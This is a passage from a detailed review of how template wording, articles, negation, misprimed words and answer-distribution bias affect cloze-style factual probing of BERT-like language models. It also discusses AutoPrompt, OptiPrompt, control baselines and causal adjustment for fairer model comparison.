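A pair such as "A robin is a kind of [MASK]" and "Robins are a kind of [MASK]" would separate these causes better, because both sentences accept the answer "bird" and have "a kind of" right before the gap. If accuracy still fell sharply in the plural, the noun or the verb would be responsible. If it didn't, the missing "is a" would be the likely cause.

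### "A" or "an" before the gap

English uses "an" before a vowel sound and "a" before a consonant sound, so the article reveals how the answer begins. In *What BERT is not*, Ettinger showed how strongly BERT-large uses this clue:

| Probe | Top five predictions |
|---|---|
| A hammer is a [MASK] | hammer, tool, weapon, nail, device |
| A hammer is an [MASK] | object, instrument, axe, implement, explosive |

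The two lists have no word in common, although both prompts ask the same thing about hammers. BERT's predictions should agree with the article, because "an tool" is ungrammatical, but this means the tester's choice of article restricts the possible answers. Always using "a" rules out correct answers such as "instrument", while choosing the article that matches the gold answer gives the model a hint.

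Ravichander and colleagues matched the article to the gold answer. "Insect" is the only one of their nine categories that starts with a vowel, so "an" in "A bumblebee is an [MASK]" leaves just one grammatical candidate. The plural version has no article, so some of the 23-point drop from singular to plural could come from losing this hint.

The published totals don't show how much of the drop comes from the insects. No category covers more than 23% of the nouns, so the insects could account for nearly all of it only if they were the largest category and BERT got every one right in the singular and wrong in the plural. That is unlikely, because on the original set of 18 nouns BERT was also less confident of the right answer in the plural for vehicles, buildings, fish and other categories.

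Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models*, avoided choosing an article. In their comparison of people and models, described earlier, they ran each affected probe once with "a" and once with "an" and combined the two sets of probabilities:

p(w) = f₁ × p₁(w) + f₂ × p₂(w)

Here p₁(w) is the probability of word w after "a", and p₂(w) is its probability after "an". The weights f₁ and f₂ are the relative frequencies of the two articles in a large collection of American English, and add up to 1. The researchers told the human participants that their answers could start with either a vowel or a consonant.

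Suppose the weights are 0.85 and 0.15, and a model completes "A moth is a/an [MASK]" with the following probabilities. All the numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Word | After "a" | After "an" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| insect | 1% | 80% | 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 80% = 12.9% |
| butterfly | 14% | 0% | 0.85 × 14% = 11.9% |
| bird | 10% | 0% | 0.85 × 10% = 8.5% |
| animal | 0% | 6% | 0.15 × 6% = 0.9% |

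A tester who used only "a" would record "butterfly", which is wrong. The combined score narrowly ranks "insect" first. If the probability of "insect" after "an" had been 70% instead of 80%, its combined score would have been 11.4% and "butterfly" would have ranked first.

Combining the predictions removes the hint but introduces another bias. With these weights, a word that starts with a vowel must be almost six times as probable after "an" as its rival is after "a" to rank above it. The weights are the same for every noun, although a writer who has just written "A moth is" is probably more likely than usual to continue with "an", because "insect" is an obvious choice. Scoring whole sentences avoids the problem, because each candidate can have its own article, as in "A moth is an insect" and "A moth is a bird".

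### Negation

Negated probes are harder to score because "A robin is not a [MASK]" has thousands of true answers. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities the model gives to a true answer and a false one, or check whether it repeats the answer it gave to the same sentence without "not".

Ettinger made the first comparison with 18 nouns, using pairs of answers such as "bird" and "tree". Both sizes of BERT gave the true answer the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones. For example, both gave "bird" a higher probability than "tree" as the last word of "A robin is not a ___".

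This is a severe failure if the model is being tested on truth, but people seldom write that a robin is not a tree. They usually deny things that someone might believe, as in "A whale is not a fish", so a related word is a reasonable guess after "not". The sentences came from an experiment in which people's brain responses also failed to adjust to "not" in the first fraction of a second after the final word. People can tell that "A robin is not a bird" is false once they have time to think.

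BERT did better on 16 items from another experiment, some of which the experiment's designers had written to sound natural. In one of these, "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very [MASK]", "easy" makes the sentence true and "difficult" makes it false. BERT-large gave the true word the higher probability in all the natural negative sentences, but in none of the less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very [MASK]". BERT can therefore respond to "not" in some sentences, though the set is too small to show how often.

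### Negating the LAMA templates

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They created 42,867 negated probes by inserting "not" or a similar word into LAMA's templates by hand. BERT-large gave "fly" a probability of about 61% in "Birds can [MASK]" and about 74% in "Birds cannot [MASK]". For "Platonism is named after [MASK]", adding "not" raised the probability of "Plato" from about 22% to 79%.

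BERT-large gave the same top answer with and without "not" for 45% of the T-REx facts in relations where many subjects share an object, 54% in relations where subjects can also have several objects, and 23% in relations that pair each subject with its own object. BERT did slightly better overall than the other language models in the study, Transformer-XL and two versions of ELMo.

The rankings of the other words also stayed similar. As a check, Kassner and Schütze compared two affirmative probes with different subjects and answers, such as probes about the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. In most groups of facts, changing the subject altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

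Repeating an answer when a probe is negated is not always a mistake. If a model wrongly answers that someone was born in Rome, repeating "Rome" in the negated probe makes a true statement. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the model understood the negation. BERT-large repeated its answer for only 0.3% of the date-of-birth probes, but Kassner and Schütze describe many of the models' predictions for those negated probes as nonsensical.

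Some predictions changed sensibly when "not" was added. BERT-large completed "Lexus is owned by [MASK]" with "Toyota", but with "not" in the sentence, its top three predictions were "Ferrari", "Fiat" and "BMW". For "The capital of [X] is not [MASK]", the top predictions were words like "known" and "listed", which are more natural there than a city name.

A better measure is how often the gold answer still ranks first after "not", because that answer is then definitely false. Rezaei and Blanco (2025), in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, report these figures for both versions of LAMA:

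| BERT-large | Gold answer first, original | Gold answer first, with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 30.0% | 24.9% |
| SQuAD | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| Google-RE | 9.8% | 2.0% |

On T-REx and SQuAD, BERT-large predicted the gold answer almost as often when "not" made it false as when it was true. RoBERTa-large showed the same pattern on T-REx, with rates of 15.5% and 14.3%. On Google-RE, "not" made a large difference, but this could be due to the model handling an unusual sentence poorly.

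### Is negation too rare in the training text?

Kassner and Schütze suspected that BERT handles "not" badly because negated sentences are much less common than affirmative ones, but their own experiment suggests that rarity is not the whole explanation. They trained BERT-base from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of sentences like "X is good" and "X is not bad", using 200 invented subjects and ten pairs of opposites. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences from its training text but only about 20% of new ones, even though the new ones could be inferred from training sentences about the same subjects.

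The model did equally badly on new affirmative and new negative sentences. Its difficulty was therefore in connecting "good" with "not bad", and having more examples of "not" didn't solve it. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, BERT classified all the new sentences correctly. The network can learn what "not" does, but this kind of gap-filling practice was not enough to teach it. (The artificial text was far simpler than English, so the result may not carry over completely.)

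Rezaei and Blanco further trained BERT and RoBERTa on negation. They gave the models pairs of sentences and trained them to predict whether the second sentence followed the first in the original text. In half of the pairs, they had reversed the meaning of the second sentence by adding or removing "not". For example, "The computer screen stayed blank" could be followed by "It didn't display any images" or "It displayed some images".

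This training cut BERT-large's false answers to negated T-REx probes from 24.9% to 5.7%, while its accuracy on the original probes fell only from 30.0% to 29.0%. The model had therefore learned to treat the two kinds of probe differently. But as Rezaei and Blanco point out, a model could reach a 0% error rate by answering negated probes at random, so a tester would still have to check whether the new answers make sense.

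### A word that the model should ignore

Kassner and Schütze also put a wrong answer and a question mark before the probe, which should have no effect. With "Talk? Birds can [MASK]", BERT-large changed its answer from "fly" to "talk". With "Microsoft? Lexus is owned by [MASK]", it answered "Microsoft".

The test used only facts that BERT-large had originally answered correctly. On T-REx relations where many subjects share an object, the model got 60% of these facts wrong when the added word was one it had considered likely, and 22% wrong when the word was random. Even with 20 neutral sentences between the added word and the probe, it got 41% wrong. A word that makes no claim could therefore cause the model to lose a correct answer, although it often repeated its answer after "not".

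### Later tests of quantifiers and other small words

Kalouli, Sevastjanova and colleagues extended this kind of test to the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT in *Negation, Coordination, and Quantifiers in Contextualized Language Models* (2022). They wrote 1,272 pairs of sentences that should not have the same answer. The table shows how often each model gave the same first answer to both sentences.

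| Type of pair | Number of pairs | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All" against "no" or "some" | 238 | 27% | 25% | 27% |
| With and without negation | 534 | 46% | 38% | 42% |
| "And" against "or" | 500 | 50% | 40% | 61% |

The models gave the same answer to both sentences in a pair least often when the pair tested quantifiers, but these pairs are also the hardest to interpret. In logic, whatever is true of all cars is also true of some cars, but Kalouli and colleagues counted a shared answer as an error because "some" usually suggests "but not all" in conversation. "Some cars have wheels" is odd but true. The pairs with "all" and "no" are a stricter test, but the published figures combine the two types of pair.

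Some of the pairs also change more than the quantifier. "All insects have [MASK]" and "No insect has [MASK]" differ in number, and Ravichander and colleagues' results show that number alone can change BERT's answer. "No insects have [MASK]" would match the first template better. ALBERT's low figure may have another cause, since the model gave similar answers whatever the noun was, for example to "All cars have an [MASK]" and "All buildings have an [MASK]".

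For negation, Kalouli and colleagues also listed words that would make each sentence false. For "A mother is not a [MASK]", the list includes "woman" and "daughter". BERT's first answer was one of the listed words in 41% of such sentences, RoBERTa's in 48% and ALBERT's in 14%. The researchers could not build a similar list for quantifiers, because even "all" rarely makes a sentence logically impossible.

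While running the tests, they also noticed that an extra space between two words could change RoBERTa's probabilities and sometimes its answer. The effect of a typing error in a template can therefore be mistaken for an effect of wording.

### Testing both abilities together

CondaQA, a question-answering test, uses the same passages to check for both stability and sensitivity. Each question comes with a passage that contains a negation and with edited versions of that passage. One edit paraphrases the negated sentence, so the answer should stay the same. Another removes the negation, which changes the sentence's meaning.

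Rezaei and Blanco trained models on this task and counted how often they answered correctly for both the original passage and an edited one. BERT-large did so for 45.7% of the questions when the edit was a paraphrase, but for only 13.6% when it removed the negation. For RoBERTa-large, the figures were 61.9% and 45.8%. Removing the negation is the more demanding test, because a model that gives the same answer regardless of the passage can do well on paraphrases. After the extra training on reversed sentences, BERT-large's score rose to 25.5% on removed negations and barely changed on paraphrases, at 45.2%.

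## Whether the answer comes from the model's memory or from the template

A reworded template may score higher because it retrieves facts that the old one missed, or because it favours an answer that is common in the dataset.

Suppose a new template for birthplaces raises accuracy from 20% to 30%. If the template improves retrieval, the extra correct answers should cover many different cities. If it biases the model towards "London", the extra correct answers should mostly be for people born in London, and the model should also answer "London" more often for people born elsewhere. The same template can have both effects.

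### Does familiar wording retrieve more?

BERT learned by filling gaps in real sentences, so it might recall a fact best from wording that resembles those sentences. The 22.7-point gain from replacing "is a subclass of" with "is a type of" fits this idea.

Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, tested it on larger models that write from left to right. They first searched the training text of OPT, a model from Meta, for exact copies of 108 prompts that asked for the topic of a news story. Only nine appeared, too few to analyse. They therefore used perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood:

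PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ))

Here N is the number of tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If every token gets a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Low perplexity means that the text fits the patterns the model learned in training.

For each task, the researchers expanded a few hand-written prompts into roughly 90 to 180 by paraphrasing and back-translation. They then correlated each prompt's perplexity with the average log probability of the correct answer. A negative correlation means more familiar prompts, which have lower perplexity, did better.

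| Task | OPT, 175 billion parameters | Bloom, 176 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story (AG News) | −0.63 | −0.62 |
| Topic of an encyclopedia entry | −0.50 | −0.47 |
| Translating a word into French | −0.48 | −0.48 |
| Giving the opposite of a word | −0.41 | −0.37 |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | −0.15 | 0.07 |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 0.35 | 0.04 |

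Familiar prompts did better on most tasks, but on film reviews OPT did better with the less familiar ones. Punctuation explains part of the result for translation. Prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and better scores. Among those prompts alone, the correlation for OPT weakened to between −0.28 and −0.38.

Choosing the three prompts with the lowest perplexity beat the average hand-written prompt by 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, but it lowered Bloom's score on AG News by 12.5 points. Familiarity is therefore useful for choosing a prompt but doesn't guarantee a better result. The correlations also don't show that familiarity is the cause, since a common phrasing may describe the task more clearly. None of the tasks tested whether a masked model could recall a fact.

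*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested factual questions directly and found no significant effect of phrasing. For each of 2,150 facts, it compared a question that closely followed the wording of the Wikipedia source with a more natural rewording. In 104 statistical tests on 13 models, none of the differences was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The tests compared overall performance, so a model could still have switched between right and wrong answers on individual facts, as Faghih and colleagues observed in other recent models.

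The same study gives strong evidence that models hold facts they fail to retrieve. When Gemini-3-Pro received the Wikipedia passage leading up to the answer, it produced 99.5% of the facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. Without the passage, it could reliably answer differently worded questions about only 84.6% and 63.3% of those facts, respectively. Models trained to reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had failed to recall when they were allowed to do so. For these models, the surrounding context and the popularity of the fact seem to matter more than the wording.

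*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tested both masked and left-to-right models and concludes that they hold more knowledge than the best single template reveals. But some of the extra correct answers may be due to chance, as with any-template accuracy.

### What the model predicts without a subject

Cao and colleagues (*Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, 2021) measured what a template contributes by itself. They replaced the subject with a second gap, as in "[MASK] was born in [MASK]", and recorded the template-only prediction, meaning the probability BERT-large gave each word in the last position. The sentence names nobody, so any preference for London over Vienna must come from the template.

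They then gave BERT-large the same templates with real subjects and counted how often it chose each answer. In more than half of the relations, these counts correlated above 0.6 with the template-only prediction. The result held whether the templates were hand-written, mined or produced by a program through training.

The correlation shows that the model most often gives the answers it predicts from the template alone, but it doesn't show that the model ignores the subject. A model could choose London and Paris more often than any other city, as the template-only prediction suggests, and still use the person's name to decide between them.

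### How a biased template can score well

An invented dataset of 100 people shows how much a preference for one answer can raise a model's score. In it, 40 people were born in London, 20 in Paris and 10 each in Rome, Vienna, Madrid and Berlin. A balanced version has 10 people born in each city.

| What happens with the template | Score, original dataset | Score, balanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| The model always answers "London" | 40% | 17% |
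| The model recalls 30% of the birthplaces in each city and gets the rest wrong | 30% | 30% |
| The model recalls 30% of the birthplaces in each city and otherwise answers "London" | 58% | 42% |

On the original dataset, the template that retrieves no facts scores higher than the one that retrieves 30% of them. Balancing the answers reverses their order. The third template scores 58%, almost twice the share of facts that the model recalled, because it also benefits from a preference for answers that happen to be common in the dataset.

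### What happens when the answers are balanced

Cao and colleagues made the same comparison with real facts. They built WIKI-UNI, a dataset with LAMA's 41 relations and about 70,000 facts from Wikidata. Within each relation, they removed the rarer answers and kept an equal number of facts for each remaining answer.

| BERT-large with hand-written templates | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common gold answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
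| Facts for which the model gave one of its five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| P@1 | 30.4% | 16.5% |

The gold answers became much more varied, but BERT's answers hardly did. It still predicted the same few answers often, and its accuracy fell by almost half. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 23.7% to 13.6%.

Fewer lucky guesses may be only part of the reason BERT scores lower on WIKI-UNI than on LAMA. LAMA's facts come from a collection that pairs each fact with Wikipedia sentences, and BERT was trained on Wikipedia. WIKI-UNI's facts come directly from a database, so some may never have appeared in a sentence BERT was trained on. A cleaner test would use only LAMA facts, selected so that each answer appears equally often.

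Cao and colleagues also tested whether completed examples before a probe do more than clarify the type of answer. Adding ten random examples, none containing the gold answer, raised BERT-large's P@1 from 30.4% to 36.2%. But when the researchers compared the gold answer only with words of the same type, such as other cities, its rank improved for 33% of the facts, worsened for 31% and stayed the same for 35%. The examples therefore helped BERT choose the right type of answer, such as a city rather than a year, but barely helped it choose the correct answer within that type.

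Templates also have a strong influence on newer models, at least small ones. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets and tested left-to-right models with up to 4 billion parameters. Changing the template typically moved the scores for the next word more than changing the question did. When the researchers forced the internal vectors for two equivalent prompts to match at one layer, the models became less sensitive to wording. (In BERT, by contrast, the grouping of vectors by template had almost no relation to consistency.)

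### A causal analysis of probing

A biased template is especially troublesome when researchers compare models, because it may suit one model better than another. To find such distortions, Cao, Lin and colleagues drew a causal diagram of a probing experiment in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?* (2022). The tester wants to know how the choice of model affects the score, but other factors influence both the model and the test. The researchers identified three resulting "backdoor paths", or links between model and score that don't reflect the model's ability.

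A model's score depends partly on the template. Ordinary habits of language shape both a model's training text and the tester's choice of words, so a template may match one model's training text better than another's. In a test with at least five templates for each relation, BERT-large's accuracy at naming the languages people speak ranged from 3.9% to 65.4%, depending on the template. Averaged over 32 relations, its accuracy was 23.5% with each relation's worst template and 46.7% with the best.

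The name used for the subject can also change the answer. BERT-large gave Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". In a test with up to five names for each subject, all four models gave the same answer across names for fewer than 40% of the facts on average.

Finally, a model's score can depend on whether its training data contained the facts. BERT's training data included Wikipedia and GPT-2's did not, while LAMA's facts come with Wikipedia sentences. The researchers trained the base versions of both models further on 99,000 of those sentences. GPT-2 rose from 16.9% to 26.8% and BERT from 37.1% to 40.2%, which narrowed the gap between them from 20 points to 13. Some of BERT's original lead therefore came from its training data.

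To remove these distortions, Cao and colleagues used a standard formula called backdoor adjustment:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σₚ Σₓ P(p, x) P(E | m, r, p, x)

E is the result of the probe, m the model, r the relation, p a template and x a way of naming the subject and object. The expression do(M = m) means that the tester sets the model independently of everything else. The right-hand side is the average result over all combinations of template and names, weighted by how likely each combination is.

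Nobody can list every valid template or say how likely each one is, so the researchers sampled several templates and names and weighted them equally. This turns the formula into an ordinary average. For example, a model that scores 60% with one template and 20% with another gets 40%.

They ranked eight models on 1,000 random sets of 20 relations. With LAMA's own templates and names, the most common ranking of all eight appeared in 25.5% of the sets. The figure was 5.5% with a randomly chosen template and name each time, and 68.5% with averaging.

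This makes a strong case for averaging over templates, but a stable ranking can still be wrong. If every birthplace template biases the answers towards London, the average will have the same bias. Averaging also doesn't change which facts are tested, so a model trained on Wikipedia keeps its advantage. Cao, Yamada and colleagues, a different group, use the same kind of average to compare people and models, with four to nine equally weighted templates for each relation.

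### AutoPrompt: searching for the best words

If wording matters this much, a program might find better templates than people can. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, built one that uses up to 1,000 training facts per relation, none of them in the LAMA test set. It works as follows:

1. The program places five or seven "trigger" tokens between the subject and the gap. Each starts as [MASK].
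2. It runs the model on a batch of training facts and computes the gradient at one trigger, which shows how changes to that token's vector would affect the log probability of the gold answers.
3. It multiplies this gradient by the vector of every word in the vocabulary to estimate which words would help most, and keeps the best candidates.
4. It tries each candidate in the template on another batch of facts and keeps the one that makes the gold answers most probable.
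5. It repeats the process and finally selects the template that did best on facts it had set aside.

BERT-base scored 43.3% on LAMA with seven triggers, 31.1% with the hand-written templates, and 34.1% with the best single templates from mining and paraphrasing. The new templates are not normal English. For example, one for the position an athlete plays is "[X] ediatric striker ice baseman defensive [MASK]".

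Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had shown. They banned proper nouns and any word that was a gold answer in the training facts, to stop AutoPrompt from writing answers into its templates. But they acknowledged that when one answer dominates the training data, the templates often just make that answer more likely. For the relation between people and their employers, one AutoPrompt template contains the fragments "NBC" and "computing", and BERT completes it with "IBM" more than 95% of the time.

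Cao and colleagues (2021) found the same problem more generally. For each set of templates, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the template-only prediction and the distribution of LAMA's gold answers.

| Templates | P@1 on LAMA, BERT-large | Divergence from LAMA's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30.4% | 12.27 |
| Mined | 39.5% | 10.40 |
| AutoPrompt | 40.4% | 10.27 |

The template sets with higher scores also produced predictions closer to the dataset's answers when the subject was left out. Three sets are too few to establish a rule, but some individual templates show the same pattern. For the city where a person worked, "[X] used to work in [Y]" scored 11.0%, while "[X] was born in [Y]" scored 40.3%, even though it states a different fact. Without a subject, the birth template's predictions had a divergence of 2.21 from the dataset's answers, compared with 19.07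 for the work template.

Other gains are less suspect. For citizenship, "[X] returned to [Y]" scored 43.6%, while LAMA's "[X] is [Y] citizen" scored zero. As with religion, LAMA's template calls for an adjective ("Norwegian") but the gold answers are nouns ("Norway"), so much of the gain may come from fixing this mismatch.

### OptiPrompt: replacing the words with numbers

AutoPrompt has to choose real tokens. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) introduced OptiPrompt, which removes this restriction by supplying vectors directly. This is possible because a model converts each token into a vector before processing it.

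1. The program places several vectors between the subject and the gap. For BERT-base, each contains 768 numbers. They can start at random or as the vectors of the words in a hand-written template.
2. It inserts the training subjects and calculates the average penalty for the gold answers: L = −(1/|D|) Σ log P(o | t(s)). Here D is the set of training facts, s a subject, o its gold answer and t(s) the template with that subject.
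3. It adjusts the vectors slightly in the direction that reduces L. BERT's own parameters stay fixed.
4. It repeats this for ten passes through 800 training facts.

Starting from the hand-written templates, OptiPrompt reached 48.6% on LAMA with BERT-base. AutoPrompt scored 42.2% in the same comparison.

Neither program saw any of the test facts, but their correct answers don't necessarily come from BERT, because Zhong and colleagues showed that the training facts help to predict the test facts. A program that always gave the most common training answer for each relation scored 17.3% on LAMA. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name scored 24.6%, partly by learning to give Chevrolet as the maker of cars with names like "Chevrolet Impala".

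### Training templates on a model that knows nothing

To test whether trained templates use such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained templates on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. The network had not learned from any text, so it had no facts to recall. Any accuracy above chance had to come from the templates' training.

OptiPrompt scored 19.9% with the random network and 50.8% with ordinary BERT-base, on a version of LAMA restricted to answers that are single tokens in all the models compared. Its vectors mostly pushed the random network toward the relation's most common answer, whatever the subject.

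AutoPrompt scored zero with the random network, but this doesn't rule out that its templates also pick up answers from the training data, because a random network is harder to steer by choosing words than by adjusting vectors. With ordinary BERT, AutoPrompt found templates for six relations that made the model give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time.

Ordinary BERT answered 50.8% of the facts correctly and the random network answered 19.9%, so for at least 30.9% of the facts, BERT was right and the random network was wrong. The share that BERT recalled could be higher, because it may also have learned some of the facts that the random network got right.

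### How much of the gain can be recall

Zhong and colleagues made a finer comparison by splitting LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact was easy if the name-based classifier could predict it, or if a BERT network that started with random parameters or random word vectors could predict it after training on the same facts. All other facts were hard.

| Templates, BERT-base | Hard facts (23,493) | Easy facts (10,546) | All facts |
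|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 24.3% | 41.5% | 31.1% |
| Mined and paraphrased | 25.6% | 47.0% | 34.1% |
| AutoPrompt | 26.7% | 68.2% | 42.2% |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0% | 75.6% | 48.6% |

OptiPrompt gained 34.1 points over the hand-written templates on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. Hard facts make up 69% of the total, so they contributed about 0.69 × 8.7 = 6.0 points to the overall gain, and easy facts about 0.31 × 34.1 = 10.6. By this estimate, 36% of OptiPrompt's gain fell on facts that the controls could not predict. For AutoPrompt, the share was only 17%. (The estimates are rough, because the published scores give each relation equal weight, whatever its size.)

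These shares are the best available guide to how much of the gain was recall, but they are not strict limits. BERT may have learned many of the easy facts, so some of the gain on them could be recall too. Some hard facts may follow patterns that the controls missed.

The results for athletes' positions show that a gain in accuracy can be misleading. The easy facts in this relation are the 397 midfielders among 952 athletes. AutoPrompt's template got every midfielder right and everyone else wrong, for a score of 41.7%. Jiang and colleagues' paraphrased template raised accuracy from 0.5% to 23.7%, the same 23.2-point gain that came from changing "plays in" to "plays at". That template got 56.7% of the midfielders right but only 0.2% of the other athletes. The change from "in" to "at" seems to have made BERT predict "midfielder" more often without helping it recall each athlete's position.

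Adding the article "a" had a similar effect. With "[X] has the position of [MASK]", BERT answered "bishop" for 9.5% of the people in LAMA. With "[X] has the position of a [MASK]", it gave that answer for 50.9%, although only 27.3% of them were bishops.

LAMA has three kinds of relation, and the trained templates scored lower than the hand-written ones on only one kind, the two relations that link countries and capitals. These relations have no common answer to exploit, and always giving the most common training answer scored 0.2%. The hand-written templates scored 68.0%, OptiPrompt 59.6% and AutoPrompt 58.0%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few templates work well for capitals and that the search has trouble finding them.

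### What each explanation leaves unexplained

Failed retrieval explains why a model can miss a fact with one template and produce it with another. But a template can evidently help a model recall facts without resembling anything in its training text. OptiPrompt's vectors don't correspond to any sentence, yet they beat the hand-written templates by almost 9 points on the hard facts. Asked where Francis Hagerup worked, BERT answered "London" with the hand-written template and "Oslo", the gold answer, with OptiPrompt.

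A preference for common answers can't explain all of BERT's success. On WIKI-UNI, always giving the most common answer would score 1.7%, but BERT-large scored 16.5%, so it must have used the subject in many cases. The preference also doesn't explain why scores on capitals differ by up to 10 points between templates, since no capital is common enough to be a good guess.

A model can also answer correctly by guessing from a name. It can guess that a person with an Italian-sounding name was born in Rome, without having learned anything about that person and without a template that favours Rome. When Zhong and colleagues used a version of LAMA without such easily guessed names, the score for hand-written templates fell from 31.1% to 21.8%, and OptiPrompt's fell from 48.6% to 38.4%.

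It is also unclear why a template favours a particular answer. The most likely source is the training text, and *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) links models' answers causally to properties of that text. If so, a phrase such as "was born in" may be good at retrieving birthplaces because it is common, but may also bias the model towards London because London so often follows it. Comparing common and rare phrasings on a dataset with balanced answers would help to separate these effects, since a preference for London would then add little to the model's score.

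## Conclusions that change when the templates change

Researchers use cloze probes to study how many facts a model knows, which of two models knows more, whether larger models know more, and whether a model associates certain traits with men or women. Changing the templates can change each of these answers, but some are much more stable than others.

### Templates and natural sentences

Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, tested 16 masked language models on ten datasets, four that use templates and six that use sentences written for individual facts. Seven of the models were trained on general English, three on biomedical text only, and six on both.

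Google-RE and T-REx include both templates and natural sentences, so the two can be compared directly. For a birth year, the template is "[X] (born [MASK])", and a natural sentence from Wikipedia is "Sullivan was born in Chippewa Falls Wisconsin in [MASK]". The models had to rank all the answers in the dataset, whatever their type.

| P@1 | Templates | Natural sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Google-RE, average of 16 models | 2.5% | 9.4% |
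| T-REx, average of 16 models | 11% | 21% |
| Google-RE, BERT-large | 11% | 27% |
| T-REx, BERT-large | 30% | 56% |

Shaier and colleagues report a largest gap of 42 points, based on a 72% score for BERT-large on the natural T-REx sentences. Their full results list 56% for the same test, which makes that gap 26 points.

Natural sentences express the relation in familiar words, but they can also contain clues to the answer. In "Allan Peiper (born 26 April 1960 in [MASK], Australia)", the country after the mask rules out most of the world's cities. BERT was also trained on Wikipedia, so it may have memorized the sentence. The higher scores therefore don't show how much knowledge the templates failed to retrieve.

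Context can raise scores even when the model has never seen the sentence. Shaier and colleagues built two datasets from 88,666 sentences in biomedical abstracts published after the models were trained, so the models can't have memorised them. The average P@1 was 12% when the missing word was a gene and 18% when it was a chemical. It was 0.2% on one of the two biomedical template datasets and 1.1% on the other. The template datasets cover different facts from the new ones, so the size of the gap means little.

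Templates also led the models to give the same answers more often. On Google-RE, ALBERT-large's top predictions included fewer than half as many different answers with templates as with natural sentences. This fits the earlier finding that BERT's most frequent answers are often the ones it predicts from the template alone.

### A near-zero score for birthplaces

Shaier and colleagues also report the average P@10 for each of the three Google-RE templates: 8.9 for "[X] (born [MASK])", 0.0 for "[X] was born in [MASK]" and 0.03 for "[X] died in [MASK]". Taken at face value, these scores mean that the models could sometimes supply a birth year but almost never a place of birth or death.

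The units are unclear. The study's other scores are fractions between 0 and 1, so 8.9 must be a percentage. But the average for all the Google-RE template probes is 9.1%, and an average can't be higher than all the values in it. The three figures add up to about 8.9, so each may be a template's contribution to the total rather than its accuracy on its own facts.

Other results also suggest that BERT can complete the birthplace template. When Cao and colleagues used "[X] was born in [Y]" to ask for the cities where people had worked, BERT-large scored 40.3%. In LAMA's example, the model ranked Francesco Bartolomeo Conti's birthplace, Florence, second.

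The scoring method is a more likely cause. A year also fits the template, and the candidate list mixed years and places. If years filled the top ten positions, the birthplace would count as a miss even if the model ranked it above every other city. RoBERTa seems to have had a similar problem with places of death, since its score rose sharply when Linzbach and colleagues added a clause indicating that the answer was a place. The near-zero figure is therefore weak evidence about what the models learned.

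### Which model comes first

Four models kept the same rank on both versions of Google-RE and both versions of T-REx: BERT-large came first, BERT-base second, ALBERT-large fourth and ALBERT-base fifth. On the biomedical datasets, the three models trained only on biomedical text took the top three places with both templates and natural sentences.

Lower positions changed much more. Bioformer, one of the biomedical models, came seventh on the natural Google-RE sentences and fifteenth on the templates. But its P@1 with templates was 0.1%, the same as the models in fourteenth and sixteenth place, and only a tie-break separated them. At scores this low, a drop of eight places is weak evidence about which model knows more.

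*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives a clearer example of a conclusion that depends on the probe. It compared BLOOM-560m, a small model that writes from left to right, with BLOOMZ-560m, a version further trained on many tasks.

| Type of probe | BLOOM | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|
| Original Wikipedia sentence with the answer missing | 25.5% | 26.3% |
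| LAMA template | 4.0% | 19.9% |
| Question, such as "Where was [X] born?" | 5.1% | 45.9% |

BLOOM and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM with further training, score almost the same on the original sentences. With LAMA's templates, BLOOMZ appears to know five times as many facts as BLOOM, and with questions, nine times as many. The study concludes that the further training added hardly any knowledge and mainly made the model better at using the knowledge it already had. A tester who had only the LAMA templates could easily have concluded that the training taught the model new facts.

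### Whether larger models do better

Templates can hide a small advantage of larger models. In Shaier and colleagues' tests, BERT-base and BERT-large tied on both template datasets, but BERT-large led by 2 points on the natural Google-RE sentences and by 4 on the natural T-REx sentences. RoBERTa-base beat RoBERTa-large on the Google-RE templates, but RoBERTa-large scored only 0.4% there, which is too low to support a claim about model size.

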